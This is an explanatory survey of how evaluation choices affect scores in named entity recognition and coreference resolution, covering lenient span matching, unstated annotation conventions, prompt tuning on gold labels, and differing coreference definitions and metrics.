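A softer matching rule usually raises the scores of trained models less than those of zero-shot models. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, tested models on case reports with 113 entity types. Their softer rule accepts any output that contains the gold text or is contained in it, as long as the entity type is correct. It raised the best zero-shot score from 21.8% to 33.7% and the best fine-tuned score from 88.0% to 91.4%, which narrowed the gap between them from 66 points to 58.

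Requiring exact boundaries can greatly lower a trained model's score. *NERdME* (2026) covers the documentation of software projects. Its best fine-tuned score for conference names fell from 82.3% when any overlap counted to 58.4% under exact match. The best zero-shot score fell further, from 77.4% to 47.6%.

Some recent models can match models trained on the dataset even under exact match. On IntLawNER, Skura and colleagues gave models definitions of the seven entity types and five worked examples. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 86.1%, compared with 84.9% for the best trained model. The differences are small, and Opus 4.6 had an advantage that GPT-5.5 lacked, because it had written the first draft of the labels. Human reviewers left 89.6% of the final spans exactly as Opus 4.6 had proposed them.

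### When lenient matching hides real errors

The similarity rule compares only characters. When one span contains the other, the similarity is twice the length of the shorter span divided by the combined length of both. "Australia" has 9 characters and "Western Australia" has 17, so their similarity is 18/26, or 0.69, which counts as a match. Han and colleagues list this pair among their examples of harmless differences, but Australia is a country and Western Australia is one of its states.

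Under this formula, when one span contains the other, the pair passes whenever the longer span is less than three times as long as the shorter, a ratio that has little to do with meaning. "Chancellor Ruiz" and "Ruiz" are the same person, but their similarity is only 0.42, so the rule rejects the answer. It also rejects "move toward war" for the gold trigger "war", at 0.33, although Han and colleagues give that pair as a reason for introducing the rule. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would exclude Australia, but it would also exclude "Keller" for "Marta Keller", at 0.67. Telling a harmless difference from a serious one requires considering what the words mean, which is one reason to use a language model as a judge.

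Accepting fragments can also hide a misreading. In the Japanese case reports, the annotators marked a phrase meaning "superficial layer of the dermis" as a single piece of tissue. A fine-tuned model split it into "dermis", labelled as tissue, and "superficial layer", labelled as a spatial concept. The softer rule accepts "dermis", even though the tissue label no longer specifies which part of the dermis was meant.

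A lenient rule also needs a limit on how often each gold span can count. Han and colleagues' published algorithm checks each output separately, so a model that returns both "Australia" and "Western Australia" for the same place gets credit twice unless the scoring program adds a limit. Yu and colleagues avoid this by pairing each gold span with at most one output, as do Han, Yagahara and colleagues.

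In event extraction, an argument also has to belong to the right event. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Challenges in Multimedia Event Extraction* (2026) points out that some studies ignore the trigger's position when they score arguments. If a sentence reports two attacks, a model can then get credit for naming the victim of the first as the victim of the second.

How much a boundary error matters depends on how the output is used. For someone searching news stories, "the University of Michigan" is as useful as "University of Michigan". A program that looks up names in a database may need the exact form, or at least a step that removes articles and titles. In a medication record, returning "5 mg" for "2.5 mg" doubles the dose, even though the two strings have a similarity of 0.8.

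In redaction, which aims to remove private information, removing too little text is worse than removing too much. If the gold span is "John Doe", blacking out "Mr John Doe" does little harm, but blacking out only "John" leaves the surname visible. *RedactionBench* (2026) considers exact match inadequate for this task because private details often have more than one legitimate boundary. But a rule that accepts any overlap would count blacking out only "John" as a success. Requiring the output to cover the whole gold span, as Yu and colleagues do, fits redaction better.

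Extraction errors matter more when the extracted details are used in calculations. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, had models extract details from scientific articles and compute statistics from them. Small mistakes in the details often made the final result wrong.

Reporting both an exact and a lenient score is therefore useful, as long as the lenient rule is stated and applied to every model. If both rules require the correct type, the difference between the scores is the loss due to boundaries alone. Someone still has to read a sample of the cases that only the lenient rule accepts to estimate how many are harmless.

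### Boundary errors that remain after label correction

Boundary errors persist after labels are corrected. Rueda and colleagues tested three models fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003 against CoNLL#, which has corrected labels, and the models scored between 96.0% and 97.1%. Boundary errors made up 39.0% of the remaining errors, more than any other kind.

Their published counts, added up by model, give a slightly lower share and show that the models differed:

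| Model | Wrong boundary | Wrong type | Returned a name not in gold | Missed a name | Share with wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R FLERT | 135 | 154 | 79 | 25 | 34% |
| LUKE | 118 | 115 | 39 | 66 | 35% |
| ASP-T0-3B | 192 | 122 | 76 | 35 | 45% |
| All three | 445 | 391 | 194 | 126 | 38% |

Boundary errors were clearly the most common kind only for ASP-T0-3B. LUKE made about as many type errors, and XLM-R FLERT made more.

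All three models had learned from thousands of names labelled under the CoNLL-2003 rules, so missing instructions cannot explain their errors. The models still left the year out of "1993 World Cup" and treated "Algerian Moslem" as one name, although the gold annotation has two. A few of the remaining cases may be debatable. For example, all three models joined "UK Department of Transport" into one name, which other annotators might accept.

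Boundary errors are not the most common kind for every model. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found that wrong types were the most common error of the language model it examined, at 38.2%. *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 65.2% of a fine-tuned model's errors on a Chinese medical dataset involved a wrong boundary, sometimes together with a wrong type. About half of the boundary errors it analysed were off by no more than two tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. A matching rule that allows two extra words would count many of those answers as correct if the model had returned too much text, but not if it had cut the name short.

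## Annotation conventions that the model was not told

A looser boundary rule still gives no credit to a model that finds the right words but assigns them a different type than the annotators did, or that marks a phrase the annotators chose to leave unlabelled. In both cases, the gold annotation may follow a consistent rule that nobody could work out from the type names.

### How CoNLL-2003 settles debatable cases

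The public task page for CoNLL-2003, *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, covers the four entity types in one sentence, but the annotators needed much more detail. Their rules go back to an earlier series of evaluations, the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), and in particular to the *MUC-7 Named Entity Task Definition* (Chinchor and Robinson, 1998).

These rules label a national team named by its country as a location and a local team named by its city as an organisation, as Rueda and colleagues explain. So when Reuters reported that Japan had beaten Syria at football, both teams counted as locations. A region named only by a compass point, such as "West Coast", does not count as an entity. "Italian", like "Austrian" in the Leeds passage, is labelled miscellaneous.

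Suppose a zero-shot model gets only the four type names and this invented passage:

> Japan beat Syria on Friday, a day after Chicago lost to Boston. An Italian scout who saw both games lives on the West Coast.

| Phrase | Gold annotation | A sensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | location | organisation |
| Syria | location | organisation |
| Chicago | organisation | organisation |
| Boston | organisation | organisation |
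| Italian | miscellaneous | nothing |
| West Coast | nothing | location |

The model's five answers reflect a correct reading of the passage, but only two match the five gold labels, so its F1 is 40%. Labelling all four teams as locations would also give 40%. Adding the rule about teams to the prompt would raise the score to 80%, then adding the rule about nationalities would raise it to 91%, and the rule about compass points to 100%.

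A model can't settle these cases from general knowledge because annotation conventions differ between datasets. MUC-6's *Named Entity Task Definition* (1995) leaves "American exporters" unmarked. CoNLL-2003 would label "American" as miscellaneous, and BBN's type list has a separate type for nationalities, religions and political groups. Conventions for country names also differ. ACE has a type for geopolitical entities, and its *GPE Guidelines* (2005) also require annotators to record whether a mention refers to the government, the people, the place or the nation as a whole.

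Conventions can differ even between versions of the same dataset, because some correctors changed the annotation rules as well as fixing mistakes. One revision of CoNLL-2003 labelled national teams as organisations, and Rücker and Akbik started from that revision when they made CleanCoNLL. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) includes a prompt for NoiseBench, which uses the CleanCoNLL labels. The prompt describes each entity type in one line, listing nationalities under miscellaneous and teams under organisations. These descriptions are more helpful than the four type names alone, but a model that followed them on the original CoNLL-2003 labels would still get the teams Japan and Syria wrong.

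The same problem affects event extraction. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) had models suggest details for the Global Terrorism Database, which records attacks around the world. Experts accepted the suggested country 92% of the time but the suggested location only about 40%. Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to the instructions, since "country" has a strict definition while "location" could mean anything from a broad region to a specific site. The models also lacked the database's codebook, which has the rules for separating overlapping categories.

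### Training a model to read the rules

An obvious remedy is to give the model the annotation guidelines. Early attempts did not work well, and *GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to what models already associate with a label. A model that strongly associates "person" with a different meaning may not follow the ACE definition, which includes pronouns.

Sainz and colleagues therefore trained a model to follow guidelines. They wrote each type as a short piece of Python code with its definition and some examples in the comments. During training they shuffled the types, removed some at random, reworded the definitions, and sometimes replaced a name such as "PERSON" with "LABEL_1". These changes meant the model had to use the definitions to identify what to extract.

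The guidelines improved results on datasets the model had not seen in training. They made almost no difference on the twelve tasks it had trained on, presumably because the model had already learned the conventions from the training labels. The average score on those tasks was 73.0% with guidelines and 73.3% without.

### Universal NER v2: the same guidelines for people and models

Newer general-purpose models follow instructions better, but they still break rules they have been given. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of texts in 22 languages, labelled for people, organisations and locations. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the same guidelines as the human annotators and deliberately did not tune the prompt.

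Claude did best, with an average F1 of 49.7% against the person who had labelled the most documents in each dataset. Human annotators averaged 74.1% against each other.

Some of the shortfall came from GPT marking too many entities. In the English part of PUD, a set of 1,000 sentences translated into many languages, people marked 682 entities and GPT marked 1,262. Even if GPT had found all 682, its precision would be about 54% and its F1 about 70%. Blevins and colleagues suspect that the models often marked things that were not names, such as generic references to organisations. Those answers can't be blamed on an unstated convention, because GPT was given the guidelines, which call for named entities.

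Capital letters may be part of the reason models mark too many entities. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) found that models of various sizes frequently tagged phrases such as "Table 1", "Section 3" and "The University" as named entities. But in Hebrew and Korean, all three models in Universal NER v2 returned 30% to 60% fewer entities than people did.

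The models also did not follow specific rules in the guidelines, which class geopolitical entities as organisations rather than locations and separate nationalities from locations. Human annotators had difficulty with organisations too. On the Korean sentences, their agreement with each other was 94.5% F1 for person entities but only 44.3% for organisations. A model that disagrees with the gold annotation about an organisation may therefore be following the rule better than the annotator did.

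Current models could also achieve higher scores than these. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are smaller, cheaper versions, all three models date from 2025, and none could discuss difficult cases with another annotator.

### Adapting guidelines written for people

Human annotators usually practise before they start by labelling a few documents, comparing their answers with the gold annotation, and discussing the differences. Two studies tried to give models a written equivalent of this training.

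Both used the NCBI Disease Corpus, a set of 793 summaries of medical papers. Its annotators found disease names and sorted them into four categories. The meanings of three of these categories are hard to guess from the category names.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific disease | One well-defined disease | "diastrophic dysplasia" |
| Disease class | A family of diseases | "autosomal recessive disease" |
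| Modifier | A disease name that describes another noun | "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families" |
| Composite mention | One phrase that names several diseases | "Saethre-Chotzen, Crouzon, and Pfeiffer syndromes" |

*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025), the first study, tested GPT-4o. Given the composite mention in the table, the model returned only "Pfeiffer syndromes" and labeled it a specific disease. It tended to skip modifiers, especially those referring to genes, and had trouble telling a specific disease from a class of diseases.

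The first prompt was short and named the categories, and the second added the original guidelines. Next, GPT-4o labelled five sample documents, and a program listed its false positives, missed mentions and wrong categories. Acting as a moderator, GPT-4o then explained the errors and revised the guidelines. In another version, a human expert revised them using the model's error report. The table shows exact-match F1.

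| Instructions | All mentions | All mentions, ignoring category | Modifiers | Composite mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 36% | 57% | 5% | 14% |
| Original guidelines | 46% | 67% | 22% | 42% |
| Guidelines revised by GPT-4o | 50% | 73% | 12% | 24% |
| Guidelines revised by a human expert | 58% | 71% | 51% | 7% |

With the short prompt, categories alone accounted for 21 points of the loss. The expert's revisions mainly helped with categories, and did slightly worse than GPT-4o's revisions when category is ignored. Clarifying one rule could also make the model worse at following another. The expert's version more than doubled the score for modifiers but reduced the score for composite mentions from 42% to 7%.

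The second study, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026), made the revision process more systematic. The model labelled ten documents, and a program grouped its disagreements with the gold labels by the pair of labels involved, such as a disease class in gold and no label from the model. The model compared the largest group with similar cases it had got right and explained the difference. It turned the explanation into a general rule with exceptions, added the rule to the guidelines, and labelled the documents again. The cycle repeated until F1 reached 90% or stopped improving.

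They tested the results on 100 other documents from each of three medical datasets. Each cell gives exact-match F1 for a short prompt, the original guidelines, and the refined guidelines.

| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 46% → 73% → 76% | 40% → 63% → 66% | 31% → 55% → 56% |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 80% → 85% → 86% | 68% → 76% → 77% | 58% → 64% → 65% |
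| BioRED (six types, including genes) | 74% → 76% → 82% | 61% → 67% → 69% | 45% → 53% → 54% |

The original guidelines helped most on NCBI Disease, adding 23 to 27 points. They added only 5 to 8 points on BC5CDR, whose two entity types are largely self-explanatory. This suggests that missing instructions caused much of the low score on NCBI Disease with a short prompt.

Refining the guidelines helped much less, adding between 1 and 5 points. The gains were statistically significant for Gemini on all three datasets, for GPT-5 only on BioRED, and for DeepSeek on none.

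A model must also be able to use the guidelines. In a pilot test, the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 10% with the short prompt, 7% with the original guidelines and 5% with the refined ones.

In one example, adding a rule fixed some errors but caused another. GPT-5 had at first marked none of the three conditions in "a family with microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature", although the gold annotations label all of them as disease classes. A new rule about lists of conditions corrected this and reduced such omissions in the ten documents from seven to one. But it also led the model to mark "copper accumulation", which the annotators had left unlabelled, in a description of Wilson's disease. The corpus does label "iron overload" as a disease mention. Its annotators used two medical databases to decide what counts as a disease, and a reader who hadn't consulted those databases would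 struggle to predict that "iron overload" counts and "copper accumulation" doesn't.

### Three questions about a convention error

To find out why a model's answer seems to break a convention, it helps to check whether anyone wrote the rule down, whether the model received it, and whether the annotators followed it.

| Apparent error | Written down? | Model received it? | Annotators followed it? | Likely cause |
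|---|---|---|---|---|
| A zero-shot model given only the type names omits "Italian" | Yes | No | Yes | Incomplete instructions |
| A model with the Universal NER guidelines labels a country as a location | Yes | Yes | Needs checking | Model error if the gold label follows the rule |
| A model fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003 labels "West Coast" as a location | Yes | Only through training labels | Yes | Model error |
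| A model labels "BUFFALO" as an organisation in "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO" | Yes | Either | No | Label noise |

Rueda and colleagues found that all three of their fine-tuned models made the "West Coast" error, although the CoNLL-2003 annotators had followed the rule. The researchers suspect the models were relying on the capital letters.

The "BUFFALO" answer is correct under the written rule because Buffalo is a local team. The annotators broke that rule in 41 such listings in the test set, so a zero-shot model given the guidelines will be marked wrong for following them.

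To answer the third question, someone has to look up similar cases in the dataset. If the annotators nearly always labelled them as the rule requires, they were following the rule. If they nearly always labelled them another way, they had an unwritten habit, which a model can learn only from examples. If the labels vary for no clear reason, adding a rule to the prompt won't help much, because any rule will disagree with some of the gold labels.

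Some datasets' annotation guidelines are not public. For such datasets, Sainz and colleagues had experts write guidelines based on the labels. These guidelines can reveal an annotation habit, but they don't show whether the dataset's creators intended it.

### Is breaking an unstated rule a model error?

The model's errors should arguably count for less because it did a different task from the annotators. They had detailed rules and often training, while the model had only a few type names, so its score depends partly on how well it guesses the missing rules. Kim, Kim and Aizawa say zero-shot scores are typically low because of a mismatch in conventions rather than a lack of knowledge. The large gains from guidelines on NCBI Disease support this view. The model probably already had the knowledge to recognise breast cancer in "breast cancer families", but the short prompt didn't explain what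 "modifier" means in the corpus.

The error should arguably count, because instructions are never complete and part of doing a job well is working out what the person probably wants. A careful contractor told to find "miscellaneous names" might ask whether "Italian" counts, or at least state an assumption. The error may also make the output unusable, whatever its cause. If a company's database stores national teams as locations, a model that labels them as organisations will produce records that don't fit. The model may also already know the rule. CoNLL-2003 has been public for more than twenty years, and Rueda and colleagues think the models they tested had probably seen the data before fine-tuning.

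Whether to count the error depends on what the score is for. If a company wants to know whether a particular model and prompt can replace its annotators, every mismatch matters, including those caused by a poor prompt. If the score is meant to measure how well the model understands text, a mismatch over an arbitrary rule shows very little, since a model can't work out from reading alone that the annotators label Japan a location and Chicago an organisation. This is true even if the model has seen CoNLL-2003, because remembering a benchmark's rules differs from understanding a text.

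The best way to tell whether a missing instruction caused an error is to add the rule to the prompt and run the model again. If the error disappears, the missing rule caused it. If the error remains and the gold label follows the rule, the model has failed to apply an instruction. By this test, missing instructions account for a large part of the low zero-shot scores on NCBI Disease but much less of those on BC5CDR. They cannot explain the low scores in Universal NER v2, where the models already had the full guidelines.

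### The risk of tuning a prompt on gold labels

Refining a prompt until the model's output better matches the gold annotation can also write the annotators' mistakes into the prompt. Both medical studies risked this because they treated every disagreement with the gold annotation as something to fix in the guidelines.

Such a procedure, applied to CoNLL-2003, could easily find cases like "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO" and add a rule that labels the second team in a fixture list as a location. This would raise the F1 score but make the extracted data worse. Testing on separate documents would not reveal the problem, because the annotators labeled those the same way.

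Small samples make this more likely. The NCBI Disease test documents contain about eight mentions each, so ten similar documents would have about 80. If 5% of those labels were wrong, there would be four mistakes. Four mistakes of the same kind would form a group more than half as large as the seven omissions that led to the rule about lists. Kim, Kim and Aizawa have the model check each new rule against the existing guidelines, which may catch an obvious contradiction but won't help where the guidelines don't cover the case.

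Tuning can also preserve an outdated convention. In the NCBI corpus, "APC" is often labelled as a disease modifier even where it refers to the APC gene, because the gene shares its name with a disease. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues think that experts labelling the corpus today would probably mark it as a gene. A rule to use the old label would raise the model's benchmark score but would be a poor instruction for building a new database of diseases and genes.

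Before adding a rule to a prompt, prompt writers should compare the gold labels behind it with the original guidelines. Rules that only reproduce annotators' habits belong in a separate prompt used only for benchmark scores. Anyone publishing a score from a tuned prompt should also report how many gold documents were used to tune it, because a model whose instructions came from gold labels is no longer strictly zero-shot.

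## Inconsistent treatment of coreference

Coreference datasets have different rules about which phrases count as mentions and when two mentions refer to the same thing. A model can group every person and object in a text correctly under one dataset's rules and still lose much of its score under another's. The problem also affects relation and event extraction, because the participants often appear in the text as "she" or "the company".

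### Three definitions of coreference

Three large English datasets show how much coreference rules differ. Experts labelled OntoNotes, which contains news, conversations, web pages and Bible text. *PreCo* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) contains about 38,000 texts from English tests for Chinese school pupils. Phrase Detectives contains texts from Wikipedia, fiction and technical writing, and players of an online game supplied its training labels. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2023) compares the three sets of rules. The table applies them to invented sentences.

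| Example | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic mentions: "Clinics need money. Clinics also need staff." | No link | Links the two "clinics" | Links the two "clinics" |
| Appositive: "Lee, a former judge, resigned." | Marked separately, not as coreference | Links "Lee", "a former judge" and the whole phrase | Marked separately, not as coreference |
| Copular sentence: "Lee is the chair." | No link | Links "Lee" and "the chair" | Marked separately, not as coreference |
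| Verb: "Sales grew, and the growth surprised Lee." | Links "grew" and "the growth" | No link | No link |

All of these choices are defensible. In "Lee is the chair", a reader can take "the chair" as a second reference to Lee or as a description of her job. Some rules also have finer conditions. For example, OntoNotes annotators would link "clinics" to "they" but not to a second "clinics".

The datasets also differ on singletons, the entities that a text mentions only once. OntoNotes annotators did not mark them. PreCo includes them, and they make up 50.8% of its mentions. LitBank, a collection of extracts from English literature, also includes singletons, but its annotators marked only pronouns and phrases for six kinds of entity, such as people and vehicles, so they would not have marked a budget or a map.

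### How singletons lower the score of a correct answer

Take this invented passage:

> Lee opened the meeting in Geneva on Friday. She showed the donors a map of the clinic, and they asked about the budget.

Under the OntoNotes rules, the gold annotation has four mentions in two chains: "Lee" with "She", and "the donors" with "they". Suppose a model finds both chains and also returns "the meeting", "Geneva", "Friday", "a map of the clinic", "the clinic" and "the budget" as singletons. It has made no errors about the text, but only four of its ten mentions are in the gold annotation, so its mention precision is 40%.

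The usual score for coreference is called CoNLL F1, after the same series of conferences as CoNLL-2003. It is the average of three F1 measures. MUC counts the links between mentions, B³ compares the gold and output chains for each mention, and CEAF-e pairs each gold chain with at most one output chain. If the scoring program keeps the singletons, the model gets these results:

| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
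|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B³ | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| CEAF-e | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| CoNLL F1 (average) | | | 66% |

MUC ignores the singletons because they have no links. CEAF-e penalises them most, since only two of the eight output chains are matched to a gold chain.

The score is also 66% under the opposite mismatch, where the gold annotation includes the six singletons and a model trained on OntoNotes returns only the two chains, because precision and recall swap values.

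Deleting singletons from both the gold annotation and the output before scoring raises either result to 100%, but the score then doesn't measure how well a model finds entities mentioned only once. That matters to someone who wants a list of every clinic in a set of reports.

Leaving singletons out of the training labels may also make the task harder to learn. Grenander, Cohen and Steedman (2025), in *Efficient Seq2seq Coreference Resolution Using Entity Representations*, trained a model to read a text in pieces of about 100 tokens. Under the OntoNotes rules, such a model has to mark or skip a new name before reading enough of the text to determine whether the name comes up again. On OntoNotes it scored 79.6%, against 82.0% for a version that saw the whole text at once. On LitBank it scored higher than that version, with 80.7% against 78.2%. Grenander and colleagues suspect that the missing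 singletons in OntoNotes explain the contrast, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

### Training under one definition and testing under another

Researchers often test a coreference model on datasets it was not trained on and treat a lower score as a failure to generalise. Porada and colleagues argue that this confuses two possible causes, a weak model and a different definition of coreference, which may also occur together. For example, if one researcher defines coreference as a relation between noun phrases and another also includes verbs, a model trained on the first researcher's data will miss the second researcher's verb links, however well it has learned the first definition.

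To see how much definitions might matter, they trained a separate LingMess model on each of OntoNotes, PreCo and Phrase Detectives. They tested these three models and LinkAppend, a larger model trained on OntoNotes, on up to seven datasets. They calculated separate scores for the kinds of mention that the datasets treat differently. The table shows B³ F1 on the PreCo test set.

| Kind of mention | Gold mentions | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo |
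|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,983 | 64.2% | 76.3% |
| Generic, such as "trees" | 3,520 | 12.0% | 70.5% |
| Modifiers, such as "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities" | 2,163 | 5.0% | 77.1% |
| Nested, such as "himself" in "he himself" | 1,760 | 11.6% | 55.9% |
| Copular, such as "the chair" in "Lee is the chair" | 1,410 | 0.8% | 63.7% |

The overall gap is 12 points, but it is 44 to 72 points for the four special kinds, which account for up to 34% of the gold mentions. A model that scores 0.8% on copular sentences makes almost no coreference links in them, because its training labels leave those links out.

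Testing in the other direction gave a similar result. On OntoNotes, the model trained on PreCo had a CoNLL F1 of 55.4%, compared with 80.9% for the one trained on OntoNotes. The PreCo model returned 1,158 mentions in copular sentences, while the gold annotation has 12. In one sentence, it linked a studio guest to the name that followed "is", which is correct under PreCo's rules.

Results on Phrase Detectives help to separate a model's overall quality from the definition of coreference it learned. The model trained on that dataset had a B³ F1 of only 36.8% even on its own test set, while the model trained on OntoNotes scored 69.8%. On generic mentions, however, the Phrase Detectives model scored 44.4% and the OntoNotes model only 8.3%. The OntoNotes rule against linking generic mentions can explain this low score, which poor general ability cannot.

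Differences in definitions don't explain every drop in score. OntoGUM was converted to follow the OntoNotes guidelines, yet the score of the model trained on OntoNotes dropped from 80.9% to 66.7% on it. The conversion may explain some of that loss, because it removed links between a phrase and a word inside it, such as "the bed itself" and "itself", which the models still predicted. But OntoGUM has so few gold mentions of this kind that much of the 14-point drop probably has other causes, including real difficulty with unfamiliar texts.

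Changing the definition can also change which model ranks first. LinkAppend beat the OntoNotes version of LingMess on four of five other datasets but lost on LitBank, 64.3% to 65.5%. Porada and colleagues suggest that LingMess did better there because it returns fewer mentions and LitBank's annotators marked only some kinds of entity. If so, missing mentions helped LingMess's score in a way that could be mistaken for better generalisation.

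Porada and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments establish correlations. They did not retrain a model on the same texts with only one rule changed. Porada (2025) further argues in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that competing definitions and conflicting rankings make it hard to draw conclusions about language understanding from these benchmarks. This problem is hard to remedy by scoring only the kinds of coreference that all datasets share, because it is often unclear exactly which kinds a dataset includes.

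### Language models in the multilingual shared tasks

An annual competition compares language models with specialised coreference systems on data in many languages. Its organisers converted existing datasets to a common format but kept most of the original annotation choices. For example, only some of the datasets include references to events.

*Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* and *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025 and 2026) report the latest two rounds. The scores are CoNLL F1, averaged over all datasets.

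| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets and languages | 22 datasets, 17 languages | 27 datasets, 19 languages |
| Best specialised system | 75.84 | 77.11 |
| Best fine-tuned language model | 62.96 | 74.32 |
| Best language model given only a prompt with examples | 61.74 | 46.19 |
| Singletons as a share of gold entities | 67.4% | 64.5% |

Fine-tuned language models cut their deficit from 13 points to less than 3 in a year. The 2026 winner among them, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, was trained first on all the datasets together and then on each one separately, to handle differences between their guidelines. That probably helped, but the model was also more than twice as large as the best one in 2025.

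The prompted systems are harder to compare. The 2025 entry used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The only prompted entry in 2026 used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and scored below the organisers' simple baseline of 54.54. Its prompt described the annotation and gave up to three examples per dataset, whereas the fine-tuned models learned from thousands of labelled mentions. Neither result shows what the strongest current models could do.

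In 2025, most language models had clearly higher precision than recall, while the best specialised system was more balanced. Novák and colleagues took this as a sign that the specialised system followed the annotation guidelines better. They added that its developers had tuned it to this collection for years, and that the language models' low scores did not match everyday experience with them. Both points suggest that annotation conventions explain part of the gap. People would have to judge the answers that the scoring program rejected to find out how much, but the competition's rankings rely on automatic scores alone.

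The main score leaves out singletons, which make up about two thirds of the gold entities. They are a smaller share of mentions, about 28% in 2026, because every other entity has at least two. When Novák and colleagues included singletons, most of the 2026 systems gained around 2 points, but systems that did not return singletons lost ground:

| 2026 system | Main score, without singletons | With singletons |
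|---|---|---|
| CorPipeEnsemble, best specialised system | 77.11 | 79.11 |
| LatticeNLP, best fine-tuned language model | 74.32 | 76.09 |
| DAggerCoref, specialised | 67.56 | 58.75 |
| Stanza, specialised | 67.00 | 68.53 |
| Baseline | 54.54 | 47.45 |

DAggerCoref is half a point ahead of Stanza on the main score, but almost 10 points behind when singletons (entities mentioned only once) are included. It returned only 315 singletons, while the gold annotation has 28,848. How much this matters depends on whether the user needs singletons.

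### Links that annotators missed

Some apparent coreference errors come from plain mistakes in the gold annotation. To find a link, an annotator has to remember an earlier mention that may be pages away. When Chen, Fan and colleagues compared a single annotator's work on PreCo with the final version, they found a precision of 87.3% but a recall of only 71.7%. They attribute most of the errors to inattention rather than unclear rules. For the test set, three people labelled each text, three others merged their work in pairs, and a vote settled the remaining differences. The training texts had only two annotators and one person to merge their labels. This shorter process reached an F1 of 87.9% when measured against the full one.

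OntoNotes has gaps too. Grenander and colleagues tried to improve their model's output by adding identical names that OntoNotes annotators had marked in a separate layer of labels. They expected these additions to be nearly always right, but precision fell slightly. They checked the supposed errors in 20 documents and found three causes:

- In 40% of cases the coreference annotation used a longer span, such as "Nelson Mandela, who was an anti-apartheid activist".
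- In another 40% the annotators had failed to link two mentions of the same name, often far apart.
- The remaining 20% involved copular sentences, such as "My mother was Thelma Wahl", which the OntoNotes rules exclude.

None of these is a misreading. The sample is small and covers errors made by a simple name-matching rule, so the percentages don't apply to language models in general. But the earlier systems that scored higher on OntoNotes must have avoided many such "errors". Grenander and colleagues see this as a sign that those systems had partly learned the annotators' habits.

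Converting a dataset to a new format can also remove links. In the 2026 competition, the baseline scored only 6.8 on a new Latin dataset. The organisers later found that the original annotators had recorded some links as pairs of mentions and others as groups, and the conversion program had ignored the groups. Once this was fixed, the baseline scored about 37. Other datasets contain links that should not be there. The Korean data seems to merge some distinct entities, and the Hindi data often puts a thing and its parts in the same chain, so a model that keeps them separate loses points.

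### The effect on relations and events

Coreference also matters in relation extraction, because a text may state a fact about "the company" after naming it only once. Here is another invented passage:

> Acme opened a plant in Leeds last year. The company hired Ruiz in May. It also bought Borel, a Swiss rival.

Suppose the annotators attach each relation to the nearest mention, while the model always uses the company's name.

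| Gold annotation | Model output | Mention-level scoring | Entity-level scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme, has a site in, Leeds | Acme, has a site in, Leeds | Match | Match |
| The company, employs, Ruiz | Acme, employs, Ruiz | No match | Match |
| It, owns, Borel | Acme, owns, Borel | No match | Match |
| F1 | | 33% | 100% |

Mention-level scoring requires the same stretch of text as the gold annotation, so two correct facts count as two false positives and two false negatives. Entity-level scoring accepts any mention in the right gold chain. The choice of scoring also affects event arguments. In the Leeds United passage, a model that names "Marta Keller" as a participant in the meeting gets no credit at mention level if the gold argument is "The Austrian coach".

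Entity-level scoring can also be too lenient. A model that returned "The company, employs, Ruiz" would get full credit even if it had not identified the company, though that answer would be useless in a database of employers. A stricter scoring program would require a name, or check that the model had itself linked "the company" to "Acme".

Entity-level scoring depends on correct gold chains. If the annotators miss one link and treat "Acme" as one entity and "The company" and "It" as another, a model that correctly links all three mentions will assign all three relations to the first entity. Only the Leeds relation matches, and the model's F1 falls back to 33%. A model that receives the list of entities in advance, as in DocRED, might identify both entries as the same company and report all three relations for each. Three of its six answers would match, for an F1 of 67%.

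*Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found errors of this kind while producing a corrected dataset, Re-DocRED. The main aim was to add missing relations, but the work also examined entities in the same document that shared a name and a type. Annotators decided whether these were one entity, had some mentions in the wrong chain, or were different things with the same name. They merged 102 pairs of entities in the 1,000 evaluation documents and 122 in the 3,053 training documents.

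Splitting one entity affects many possible relations. In a document with 20 entities, it raises the number of ordered pairs from 380 to 420. Across the whole evaluation set, however, there was only about one merge for every ten documents, so the repairs removed roughly 1% of the pairs. The check would have missed an entity split between two different names, such as a person's real name and a pseudonym.

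### Real failures to follow an entity

Some answers are wrong under every definition. PreCo's rules would allow a link between "Lee" and "the chair", but no dataset's rules would allow one between "they" and "the clinic" in the Geneva passage. When a model's link differs from the gold annotation, it helps to check whether another established dataset's rules would allow it. If so, the difference probably comes from annotation conventions; otherwise, the link is most likely a model error.

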